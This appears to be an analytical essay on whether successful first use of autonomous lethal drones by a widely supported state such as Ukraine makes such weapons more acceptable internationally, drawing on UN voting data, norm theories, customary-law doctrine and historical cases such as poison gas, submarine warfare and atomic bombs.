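# How first use by a widely supported country affects the acceptance of contested military AI

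## The claim and how it can be tested

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said publicly that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without any human control in a battlefield test about two years earlier. That August, Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, wrote in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the Ukrainian government had not confirmed the account. The account raises the wider question of whether other states come to accept a disputed military technology when a widely supported country is the first to use it and the use succeeds.

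The main case is Ukraine since Russia's invasion in February 2022, which most governments condemned. Drones and software became central to the war, and by May 2025 drones caused roughly 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025). Before the war, governments had argued for years about whether machines should make decisions to kill, without agreeing on a binding rule. Many of these governments wanted Ukraine to win, and Ukraine became one of the most visible users of the new technology.

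### Terms

A norm is a shared expectation about what conduct is acceptable for states, whether or not it is written into law. Normalization is the process by which states come to treat once-disputed conduct as ordinary. Using either term does not imply approval of the conduct. In *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, points out that slavery was once a norm.

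An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording is close to the US Defense Department's, but states have no agreed definition, according to the UN's disarmament office as cited in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Two other uses of AI are less autonomous. In AI-assisted targeting, software finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person formally approves the attack. In terminal guidance, onboard software steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target, usually one a person has chosen. For example, a pilot picks out a truck, the software locks on, and the drone finishes its run even if jamming cuts the radio link.

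On paper, these cases differ in human approval, meaning a person's decision to authorize a particular attack. In practice, this approval can involve little judgment. Bode told Ruigrok about air defense systems in which an operator receives a proposed target and must answer yes or no, sometimes in as little as ten seconds. Two armies can truthfully report that a human approved every strike even if one exercises far less judgment than the other.

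Diplomats discuss this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its restrictions are set out in separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems has met under the convention since 2017. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The talks had produced no binding rules when Mako wrote, three months before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference was due.

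### The causal chain

The claim begins with sympathetic first use, which is an early and visible combat use of a disputed capability by a belligerent whose cause many other states support. According to the claim, governments and campaigners who would normally object say little because the cause is popular. The weapon works, and its success leads other armed forces to buy or build it. It then becomes harder to object that respectable states do not use such weapons, since they now do.

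Evidence for the separate links is uneven. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, openly expresses the idea that a just cause should soften criticism, and presents the issue as a country at war balancing survival against ethics. The article shows how some Ukrainians would like others to see the matter, but it is not evidence that foreign governments see it that way. At least one foreign minister was plainly alarmed. AI Frontiers reported that Austria's Alexander Schallenberg described events in Ukraine as the "Oppenheimer moment of our generation."

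The advertising is easier to document. "If your drone hasn't been tested in Ukraine, it's still just a toy," the Ukrainian parliamentarian Oleksandra Ustinova tells foreign partners, by the same account. Adoption is visible too, but not always of contested technology. AI Frontiers lists a British drone called StormShroud that incorporates lessons from Ukraine, but it jams enemy radar, a use hardly anyone disputes. The Virtus, a munition from the German startup Stark, is closer to the contested kind because it has autonomous targeting capabilities. Still, a company offering such a munition doesn't show that a government has decided to let it pick targets alone.

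Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal that the first state to normalize fully autonomous lethal strikes "will reset expectations for everyone ..." He reasons that once the capability proves effective, going back becomes very hard, and even states that would rather keep a person in the decision face growing pressure to adopt it. He argues that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, its opponents will feel compelled to automate their defenses because people react too slowly. He adds that governments may start adapting before anyone has confirmed the facts.

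That argument rests only on effectiveness and fear, so it would apply equally if the first user had been Russia or a state with no international support. Mako also offers it as a forecast in support of advice to Washington, and names no earlier weapon that followed the pattern. The claim about sympathetic first use is stronger and more specific, because it says the user's popularity also increases acceptance. It therefore most needs evidence that a popular cause mutes criticism.

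### How widely states support Ukraine

Votes in the UN General Assembly are the obvious measure of international support for a country. All 193 members have a vote, and the Assembly has repeatedly taken up the war in Ukraine. *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026), from the Dutch institute Clingendael, calls the Assembly "a key moment to gauge support for Ukraine."

On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, 141 states (73 percent of UN members) voted for the General Assembly's *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022), and 5 voted against. The majority included most of the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Crisis Group's *U.N. Votes Reveal a Lot About Global Opinion* (2023). On 24 February 2025, Ukraine's text passed with 93 votes (48 percent of members), and the United States, under a new administration, voted against it alongside Russia, according to the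 UN's *General Assembly* record of the session.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022, condemning the invasion | 141 | 5 | 35 | For |
| February 2025, Ukraine's text | 93 | 18 | 65 | Against |
| February 2025, US text after European amendments | 93 | 8 | 73 | Abstained |
| February 2026, call for a ceasefire | 107 | 12 | 51 | Abstained |

The 2026 vote was on a different text, so the apparent partial recovery in the UN's *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* may not reflect greater support. A state can want a ceasefire without taking a side, and the Gulf states, which abstained, cited the ongoing peace talks. Clingendael, writing shortly before the 2026 vote, found that support had gradually decreased since the full-scale invasion.

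Support differed widely between regions, which the averages don't show. In the March 2022 UN General Assembly vote on Ukraine, 28 African states voted in favor, 1 (Eritrea) voted against, 17 abstained and 8 took no part, according to CSIS's *Why African Countries Had Different Views on the UNGA Ukraine Resolution*. Later that year, 30 African states backed a resolution declaring Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions illegal, the highest count in DIIS's *How African states voted on Russia’s war in Ukraine*. By February 2025, APA News counted only 10 African votes for Ukraine's resolution, with 8 against and 22 abstentions.

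Votes in Asia changed less. The Diplomat's *How Did Asian Countries Vote in the 2025 UN Resolution* (2025) found that seven of the ten members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN still voted for Ukraine in 2025, while India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka abstained and no Central Asian state voted in favor. The clearest changes were in the Pacific, where Palau and the Marshall Islands went from yes to no and Micronesia went from yes to abstaining. All three are tied to Washington by treaties of free association, and a draft from six days before the vote still listed them as sponsors. Their 2025 votes are better evidence of American pressure than of their feelings toward Ukraine.

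Votes are also a crude gauge because governments cast them for different reasons. The CSIS analysis found that Uganda abstained out of non-aligned neutrality and South Africa because it wanted mediation, while Kenya voted yes because its own borders are a legacy of empire. A government that votes to defend borders may still object to how Ukraine fights. Silence about Ukraine's autonomous weapons is most informative when it comes from supporters that have pressed for limits on such weapons, because a state that never objected to them would probably have stayed silent anyway.

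If sympathy protects a user from criticism, the protection also depends on how much sympathy remains when people learn of the use. The reported drone test took place in 2024, between Assembly votes in which 141 countries backed Ukraine in February 2023 and 93 did in February 2025. The news came out in 2026.

### First use, first news and missing norms

A use that nobody knows about cannot set a public example, so first use must be distinguished from first publicized use. It is unclear whether Ukraine or Russia came first in either sense. Mako wrote that the Ukrainian test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. But in May 2025, a year before Kokhanovskyy spoke, AI Frontiers reported a claim by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, that Russia was deploying exploding drones that found and struck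 targets without an operator. Ukraine may have used such weapons first and Russia's use may have been publicized first, but each account relies heavily on the word of one Ukrainian.

Secret use can still change norms within an army. Bode's research follows norms that grow out of design, testing and routine, often long before diplomats debate the technology. Soldiers and engineers who have grown used to a practice may regard it as normal even if the public has never heard of it. This process doesn't depend on a sympathetic audience, so it complicates the claim and also offers a rival explanation for acceptance.

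It also matters whether there was a norm to weaken. A treaty has banned antipersonnel mines for its members since the late 1990s, so a member that leaves visibly gives up a commitment. No such treaty covers autonomous weapons, so if governments don't object to Ukraine's test, their silence doesn't show whether they are abandoning an expectation that humans decide or never held it.

Some expectation seems to have existed. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that choose and attack targets by themselves, and US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Governments rarely deny doing things they think nobody objects to. However, Ukraine would have military reasons to keep quiet about a new weapon regardless of the norm. Comparing what a given state said before 2022 with what it said afterward provides better evidence.

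### Four tests

Evidence that governments criticize a popular state less than an unpopular one for the same conduct would support the claim. Equal criticism or equal indifference would count against it.

The summer of 2026 produced two roughly comparable cases, one Russian and one Ukrainian, but they differ in two important respects: who was killed and how good the evidence is. On 6 July a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Specialists examined the wreckage of that drone, whereas the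 public evidence that Ukraine's drones killed soldiers is a manufacturer's account. A harsher response to Russia could therefore be a response to the civilian deaths rather than to Russia's use of the weapon. Opinion also varies on the weapons themselves. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) notes the Red Cross's vehement opposition to AI weapons without human involvement, but also cites experts who think them safer.

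The claim gains support if governments that later use contested military AI defend it by citing Ukraine's use. It loses support if they appeal only to their own security, existing law or what their enemies do. Either result could mislead, since a government can cite Ukraine to justify a decision it had already made, or follow Ukraine's example without saying so.

If a state outside the war loosened its rules on human approval, or dropped its support for a treaty, after watching Ukraine, that would be evidence for the claim. Policies that stayed the same, grew stricter, or were already changing before 2022 would be evidence against it. The timing of a policy change is not enough to show that Ukraine caused it. Bode told Ruigrok that the United States went from strong skepticism about regulation to more openness to nonbinding principles under the Biden administration, and has lately turned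 back toward deregulation. Changes of government in Washington could explain those shifts at least as well as events in Ukraine.

If the claim is right, acceptance of a contested military AI system should grow more after a popular state uses it successfully than after an unpopular state uses it with equal success. If armies copy whatever works, regardless of who used it, the claim fails this test.

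The rival explanation is serious. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Such incentives also affect countries with little foreign support, as does the urge to retaliate. "We must accept the enemy's brutality and act accordingly," a Ukrainian guardsman named Illia told AI Frontiers. The ideal comparison would hold the weapon and the result fixed and change only the user. Wars do not allow this. Survey experiments can do it by randomly assigning the user, though they measure what the public says, not what defense ministries do. Without such a comparison, a case could meet the other three tests and still mislead. Governments might judge Ukraine leniently, cite its example and relax their own rules, but relax them only because the drones work.

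## Theories of how use in war changes what states accept

*How Norms Die* (2014), an article on torture and assassination in American security policy, points out that research on international norms has mostly examined how states come to accept new restraints and assumed that change runs toward stricter control. First use of contested military AI by a widely supported country would loosen a restraint, so the main theories need some adapting to cover it.

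### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the spread of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. The Genevan banker Henry Dunant did this after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, when commanders treated captured medical staff as spoils of war. In the second, the cascade, states that have adopted the norm press others to join, and governments give in even without domestic pressure because they want to seem legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. In the third, internalization, people stop debating the norm, just as few now ask whether army medics should be protected.

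Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, about a third of those that then existed, and some 48 more adopted it over the next 20 years. About 60 states supported a ban on antipersonnel mines in May 1997, and 124 supported the Ottawa treaty by December. Both campaigns succeeded, and their tipping points are visible only in hindsight. Finnemore and Sikkink called their estimate tentative and noted that nobody had yet explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when they will.

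They also argue that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain both produced mines, so their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 mattered. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, and their example is South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the mine ban influenced other African states in particular. They expect norms to spread from countries that others see as successful and desirable models. These countries need not be powerful. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote well before the United States and Britain did.

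This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a country like Ukraine, which is not a great power, could change expectations about weapons. But South Africa used its standing to openly endorse a restriction. A country's standing may not also make the weapons it uses more acceptable, especially if the country plays down that use. Finnemore and Sikkink add that wars tend to discredit ideas associated with the losing side, so the effect of Ukraine's example may depend partly on how the war ends.

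The theory doesn't rule out a permission spreading in the same way as a prohibition. Finnemore and Sikkink note that people who promote a norm never think it is a bad one. Arms makers and defense ministries can be norm entrepreneurs too. They may also need far less support than campaigners for a ban, since a ban can have little effect if a handful of producers stay out of it. But one important holdout doesn't always stop a prohibition from spreading. The United States refused to join the mine treaty, and the norm against mines spread anyway.

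Their advice on evidence is useful whether a norm is strengthening or weakening. A norm leads governments to justify themselves. American officials explained at length why they needed mines in South Korea. They would have had no reason to do so if nobody had thought mines objectionable. By the same logic, if armies used autonomous weapons and their governments no longer felt any need to explain why, that would suggest that the expectation of human control had faded.

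### Norms that grow out of use

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, criticized models like the life cycle for treating norms as the product of open debate, when norms also emerge from practices, the routine ways in which armies develop, test, train with and use weapons. They also argued that scholars have concentrated on fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern what is morally right. Scholars have, in their view, neglected procedural norms, which concern what suits an organization, such as efficiency, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy.

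In their alternative, change can begin with procedure. A remotely controlled weapon must send information to a person and wait for a command. This is slow and leaves the communication link open to interference, so letting the machine decide looks like good engineering. Once one armed force does it, others feel pressure to keep up. The practice becomes normal, and what armed forces adopted for efficiency comes to seem right. By the time diplomats discuss the subject, routine practice may already have determined what "meaningful human control" means.

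Bode and Huelss's main example is the American use of remotely piloted drones against suspected terrorists, which they conclude set a precedent that other states can now exploit. Officials defended the strikes as effective and as a way to protect American troops, and 75 percent of American voters approved of them in a 2013 poll. The poll is weak support for Bode and Huelss's conclusion because it was taken after years of strikes and doesn't show what voters would have thought beforehand. It also covered only Americans, and the acceptance at issue is that of other countries.

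Bode and Huelss acknowledged that some procedural norms work against autonomy. Armed forces are organized around control, and the US military canceled several autonomous programs after investing heavily in them. Bode and Huelss still expected the perceived advantages of autonomy to outweigh these norms.

In Bode and Huelss's account, the popularity of the country using the technology plays no part in how a practice starts. It could matter later, once the practice becomes public. They observe that protecting one's own soldiers can count as both efficient and morally appropriate, and foreign audiences may accept that more readily from a country defending itself against invasion. Sympathy could therefore play a role within their theory, though they don't make this argument themselves.

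It is harder to decide what counts as a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately kept norms separate from behavior so that they could ask whether one affects the other. Bode and Huelss reject that separation. If a widespread routine is itself a norm, then it is nearly true by definition that use changes norms. To show that a routine has become a shared expectation, researchers would want evidence that soldiers or officials consider it proper, such as doctrine that includes it or criticism of colleagues who depart from it.

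### When a violation weakens a norm

If states already expected a person to decide on each attack, the first fully autonomous attack would violate a norm, but norms often survive violations. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying, including those against torture and against using mercenaries. They found that none had disappeared, though states had narrowed them, replaced them or stopped needing them. Percy and Sandholtz argue that a norm can withstand even a great deal of noncompliance because it is part of a larger structure of related norms.

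How a violator defends itself seems to matter more than the violation itself. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes challenges to a norm's validity from challenges to its application. A government would be contesting the validity of human control if it said machines should be free to choose human targets. It would be contesting only the application if it said its commander had exercised enough human control by choosing the area and the hour. Across six cases, among them the torture prohibition, the moratorium on commercial whaling and the transatlantic slave trade, norms tended to weaken under challenges to their validity but stayed robust under disputes about application, unless those disputes became permanent.

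This complicates the claim about first use by a widely supported country. A country that depends on foreign goodwill has good reason to insist that it respects the norm and to dispute only the details. The evidence from Zimmermann and colleagues suggests that this would do less damage to the norm than open defiance by a state with little goodwill to lose. The danger would be that other states accept a series of small reinterpretations because the country is popular, and the argument over what counts as human control is never settled.

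Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, concluded from six case studies that when challengers are stronger than defenders, a precise norm in a changing environment tends to die because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope. The norm of human control over weapons is vague, but the technology and politics around it are changing, so it fits neither pattern fully. Its vagueness makes gradual narrowing more likely than an open break, and narrowing would be harder for outsiders to notice.

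Condemnation can strengthen a norm, particularly when it comes from a body with the authority to interpret the rule. Lesch's *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* shows this with European human rights institutions, which defined torture for human rights law in the 1960s and 1970s when they had to judge the conduct of Greece and the United Kingdom. The CCW talks have no comparable role, since states use them to negotiate texts and not to rule on particular attacks.

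Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) criticizes a study for judging the torture norm partly by the American public's apathy, and argues that the reaction of other states was a better indicator. For the same reason, Ukrainian enthusiasm for drones is weak evidence of acceptance abroad.

### Customary law and silence

Some repeated practices become binding law without a treaty. The standard guide to when this happens is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body that works to develop and codify international law. The General Assembly took note of the conclusions in December 2018 (International Law Commission, *Identification of customary international law*).

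A customary rule requires a general practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, and that states follow out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call opinio juris. Doing something because it is convenient or politically useful doesn't count, however many states do it. For example, states roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it.

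Deploying a weapon can count as state practice, but a customary rule requires general practice, and one country's use is far from general. The International Law Commission sets no minimum period for a rule to form, but it says there is no "instant custom." Other states must also know of a practice before it can contribute to a rule. Ukraine's reported test of fully autonomous drones meets these conditions poorly, because the conduct of private companies isn't state practice, and when the story spread the government had neither confirmed the developer's account nor claimed a legal right to carry out the test.

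The commission cites the International Court of Justice, which held that even a state that breaks a rule confirms the rule by appealing to its exceptions in defense of its conduct. This fits the finding about disputes over application, though the court's holding concerns law, not expectations in general.

Under the *Draft conclusions*, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful, but only if the state knew about the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and faced circumstances that called for a response. Those circumstances may exist when the practice harms the state's own interests or rights. Few governments outside the war could claim that a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian soldiers harms theirs. Russia could, but its objections would not be evidence of how sympathy for Ukraine affects what states accept.

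Legal scholars disagree about how much to read into a state's silence. *State Silence as Acceptance* (2024) lists both acceptance and opposition among its possible meanings. In *Quantum of Silence*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) studied the law on when states may resort to force and found no amount of silence that has a clear legal effect. They also noticed that scholars who treat silence as significant usually do so to support broader claims to use force. They studied decisions to go to war rather than the choice of weapons, but the same caution applies to weapons, since a government may keep quiet because it depends on the user for aid or has no settled view.

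For autonomous weapons, the more practical legal question is whether use could prevent a ban from forming. Bode and Huelss wrote in 2018 that no specific rule banned such weapons, so their users had no ban to overturn. A customary ban would need the participation of the states most involved in the activity, which the commission calls "specially affected." Such a ban is unlikely to develop if the armies able to field autonomous weapons do so openly. Practice can shape expectations even when it falls well short of custom. Bode and Huelss judged that American drone strikes met neither requirement for customary law, yet had created a status quo that was hard to challenge.

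### An illustration with nine states

This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate how much one sympathetic user could matter. Nine states are deciding whether to openly accept a disputed weapon. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other states that must have accepted the weapon before it will. The thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9.

Suppose a tenth state uses the weapon and the others treat its use as a respectable precedent. One state has now accepted the weapon, which is enough for the state with a threshold of 1 to accept it too. That makes two, which is enough for the next state, and so on until all nine have followed. If the others dismiss the tenth state as a pariah, they don't count its use, so the total stays at zero and none of them accepts the weapon. In this example, attitudes toward a single country determine whether all nine states accept the weapon or none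 do.

However, this result is sensitive to small changes in the thresholds. If the lowest threshold rises from 1 to 2, no state follows a sympathetic user, because every state is waiting for at least two others.

| Users at the start | Thresholds of the nine states | States that follow |
|---|---|---|
| One, treated as a precedent | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
| One, dismissed as a pariah | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
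| One, treated as a precedent | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| Two, both treated as precedents | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
| One, treated as a precedent | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |

In the last row, the fifth state waits for six others to accept the weapon instead of five, so acceptance stops with four followers. Small differences in caution, which outsiders would struggle to observe, can determine how many states follow a precedent.

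It also matters which states are sympathetic. Suppose that in the original example the state with the threshold of 1 disregards the user while the other eight admire it. Nothing happens, because each of the eight is waiting for another state to go first. Support for Ukraine is also uneven, and its example would have the most effect if the governments closest to accepting autonomous weapons were among its supporters.

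Real governments don't have fixed thresholds. They watch some countries more closely than others, and they can change their minds. The example also doesn't show that the first user's respectability matters, because the same cascade would occur, and a pariah could start it, if each state only counted the armies that had used the weapon successfully.

### The case that armies copy what works

That second version is the main rival explanation, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz developed a detailed theory along these lines in a 2010 book. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review *The Diffusion of Military Power*, this adoption-capacity theory holds that once states know about a military innovation, its spread depends mostly on how much the innovation costs and how much an organization must change to use it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military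 Power* gives recruiting, training and operations as examples of what may have to change.

Innovations that require different amounts of money and reorganization therefore spread differently. Carrier warfare required a great deal of both, so most navies focused on submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less organizational change, and many states that could have built them chose to rely on their alliance with the United States. Suicide bombing was more an organizational problem than a financial one. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older and previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Government approval of the first users probably does not explain why suicide bombing spread.

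The theory gives strong reason to think that autonomous weapons would spread whether or not other states sympathized with the first user. Bode and Huelss described many existing weapons as "arguably only a software update away" from greater autonomy. If so, the cost is modest and many states can afford it. Seeing the technology work in combat then makes it a safer investment, and an army whose opponents already have such weapons has a further reason to buy. The main obstacle is organizational, because officers are reluctant to hand over decisions, and that reluctance would vary from one army to another.

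The rival theory can also explain why Ukraine's friends might be the first to adopt autonomous weapons after Ukraine. They train Ukrainian soldiers, work with Ukrainian companies and have a better view of what succeeds at the front. That information alone could lead them to adopt the weapons sooner than other states. Early adoption by sympathetic countries would therefore not show that sympathy had made the weapons acceptable. Testing that would require comparing countries with similar access to Ukrainian experience but different attitudes toward the war.

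In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics objected that Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility, and argued that size was a better measure. This objection affects the evidence about suicide bombing more than the general idea that cost and organization matter. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz accepts that norms influence some decisions, though he thinks his theory gives a more complete explanation.

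A more important limit is that the theory is about which states acquire a weapon, and a state can acquire one without defending it in public. A country too poor to buy autonomous weapons can also vote against restricting them. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that developing states may buy high-tech arms for status rather than fighting power, in which case the reputation of earlier buyers could matter after all.

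### Where the theories disagree

All of the theories allow for a weapon to spread after a popular, well-known army uses it successfully. They differ more in the situations in the table below. The entries are inferences from each theory, and the life cycle column assumes that a country's standing carries over to its weapons.

| Situation | Norm life cycle | Norms from practice | Adoption capacity |
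|---|---|---|---|
| A popular and an unpopular state have equal success | More acceptance after the popular state's use | Routine use spreads in both cases | Equal adoption, if both uses are equally well known |
| A popular state's weapon performs badly | Some acceptance still possible | Depends on whether its army keeps using the weapon | Little adoption |
| The use stays secret | No effect on other states | The user's own army may come to see it as normal | No copying until others find out |
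| A rich, capable state dislikes the user | It holds back | It follows if its rivals do | It adopts |
| A poor state admires the user | It defends the weapon publicly | Little change without use of its own | It does not adopt |

Comparing use by a popular state with use by an unpopular one is the best test of the claim, because both rival theories predict that popularity will make little difference. Survey experiments can approximate this comparison more closely than the war itself does.

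More than one theory may be right, because they explain partly different things. Money and organization could determine which armies field autonomous weapons, while opinion of the first user could affect which governments object. Researchers therefore have to examine purchases and public positions separately. A country that buys autonomous drones while still calling for a treaty fits adoption-capacity theory well. A country that buys nothing but drops its support for a treaty after Ukraine's success would be much better evidence that norms had changed.

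The order of events can help distinguish the norm life cycle from change through practice. If norms spread mainly by persuasion and imitation among governments, as the life cycle theory holds, public statements should shift before most armies change their routines, or at about the same time. If norms change through practice, as Bode and Huelss argue, armies should first change their training, doctrine and the design of their targeting software, and diplomats should later adjust their language to match.

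## Earlier contested weapons and who used them first

A few earlier cases allow rough comparisons between popular and unpopular users of disputed weapons. Germany introduced poison gas and unrestricted submarine warfare during the First World War, when much of the world was against it. The United States used submarines and atomic bombs against Japan in the Second World War. It began killing suspected terrorists with drones soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it had wide sympathy abroad.

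### Poison gas

At the Hague Conference of 1899, governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, though nobody had yet developed one. They agreed largely because they didn't expect the ban to matter much, according to *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald's study of why states have so rarely used chemical and nuclear weapons.

Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, Belgium, in April 1915. It argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers apart with artillery, which challenged the reason for banning it. Britain retaliated with gas that September, and other armies followed. By 1918 both sides had used gas heavily, and the users included countries that later helped write the peace treaties.

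Use by respectable countries did not make gas an acceptable weapon after the First World War. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosives and banning only attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, nevertheless pushed through a treaty clause banning all first use. The treaty never took effect, but the clause became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which described gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*).

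Price and Tannenwald attribute this outcome partly to luck. In the United States and Britain, the chemical industry and the officers responsible for gas warfare exaggerated the danger of new gases, hoping to win tariffs and save their departments. This frightened the public and strengthened the campaign for a ban. The forgotten declaration of 1899 also helped, because diplomats could present each new treaty as restating an existing rule. NTI's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* identifies that declaration and the Versailles treaty of 1919 as the main earlier bans that the protocol invoked.

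Twenty years after Ypres, Italy used gas in Ethiopia despite having joined the protocol. It argued that Ethiopia was unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation," not that gas was a humane weapon, as Germany had. An American senator, David Reed, had made a similar exception when he opposed the protocol because it would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race" it fought. Both excuses depended on contempt for the victim and had little to do with the user's popularity.

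During the Second World War, the main powers avoided using gas against each other. Fear of retaliation explains part of this, but Price and Tannenwald point out that the United States also held back against Japanese troops in tunnels and caves, where gas would have been very effective and Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind. They argue that the stigma against gas had kept armies from preparing to use it as a standard weapon.

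Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s is a closer test of the claim about sympathetic users. Many Arab and Western governments preferred Iraq to revolutionary Iran, and Iraq used gas repeatedly. It didn't admit this until the last year of the war, and even then it endorsed the general ban while claiming a right to defend its territory. Governments met in Paris in 1989 to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol, and in 1993 they opened for signature a convention that also banned possession. Support from powerful governments may have protected Iraq from punishment, but it did not make gas acceptable. The comparison with autonomous weapons is limited because Iraq was breaking a treaty rule some sixty years old, and no comparable rule covers autonomous weapons.

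### Unrestricted submarine warfare

Before 1914, a warship generally had to stop an enemy merchant vessel and get the people aboard to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main protection. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning. That May, a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing nearly 1,200 people. American protests persuaded Germany to limit the attacks for a time, and its return to unrestricted attacks in 1917 helped bring the United States into the war. In 1936 the main naval powers restated the old rule in a protocol signed in London, and Germany joined it.

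The United States broke this rule within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when it ordered its Pacific Fleet to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The historian Joel Holwitt found that the order came from an operational reading of an existing plan, not directly from President Roosevelt, according to Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*. This fits the theory that norms change through routine military work before anyone debates them in public. The campaign also succeeded, with American submarines sinking more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost in the war.

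Reactions to Germany in 1915 and the United States in 1941 were very different, which is consistent with the claim, but so were the circumstances. In 1941, Japan had just attacked without warning, Germany was already sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic, and most governments that might have objected were fighting on the American side.

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, the admiral who had commanded Germany's submarines. The judges found that he had violated the 1936 protocol but declined to base his sentence on those violations, because Britain had ordered its forces to sink ships on sight in one area in 1940 and the United States had done the same across the Pacific. Allied practice had made the rule harder to enforce but had not made the conduct lawful.

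Scholars disagree about how much of the rule survived. Panke and Petersohn wrote in 2012 that the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare had disappeared, but Percy and Sandholtz dispute their work. The 1936 protocol is still in force. No navy has fought a submarine campaign against merchant shipping on the scale of the world wars since 1945, so there is little evidence of whether a major power would obey the protocol.

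### Atomic bombs and blinding lasers

The atomic bomb is the strongest evidence against the idea that a popular country's success makes a weapon acceptable. The United States was on the winning side of a war with broad international support, and Japan surrendered days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. Price and Tannenwald write that Americans widely supported the bombings and defended them on moral grounds. Planners saw them as a continuation of the firebombing of Japanese cities, which had caused more destruction in Tokyo a few months earlier. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to drop as many bombs as were ready.

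No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the twenty years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For about the first ten of those years, the United States faced crises in Berlin, Korea and Indochina with little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Price and Tannenwald argue that a stigma developed after 1945, especially once far more powerful hydrogen bombs made nuclear weapons look disproportionate by any existing standard. They also acknowledge other reasons for restraint, including chance, a shortage of bombs and doubts about their usefulness. The comparison with autonomous drones is imperfect, since a drone that kills one soldier is unlikely to inspire the same dread as a hydrogen bomb.

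No country ever set an example for others by using blinding lasers first. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could damage eyesight, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, and the United States dropped its opposition shortly before members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol in October 1995. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but allows rangefinders and other military lasers that might blind someone by accident, so armies gave up little that they already relied on.

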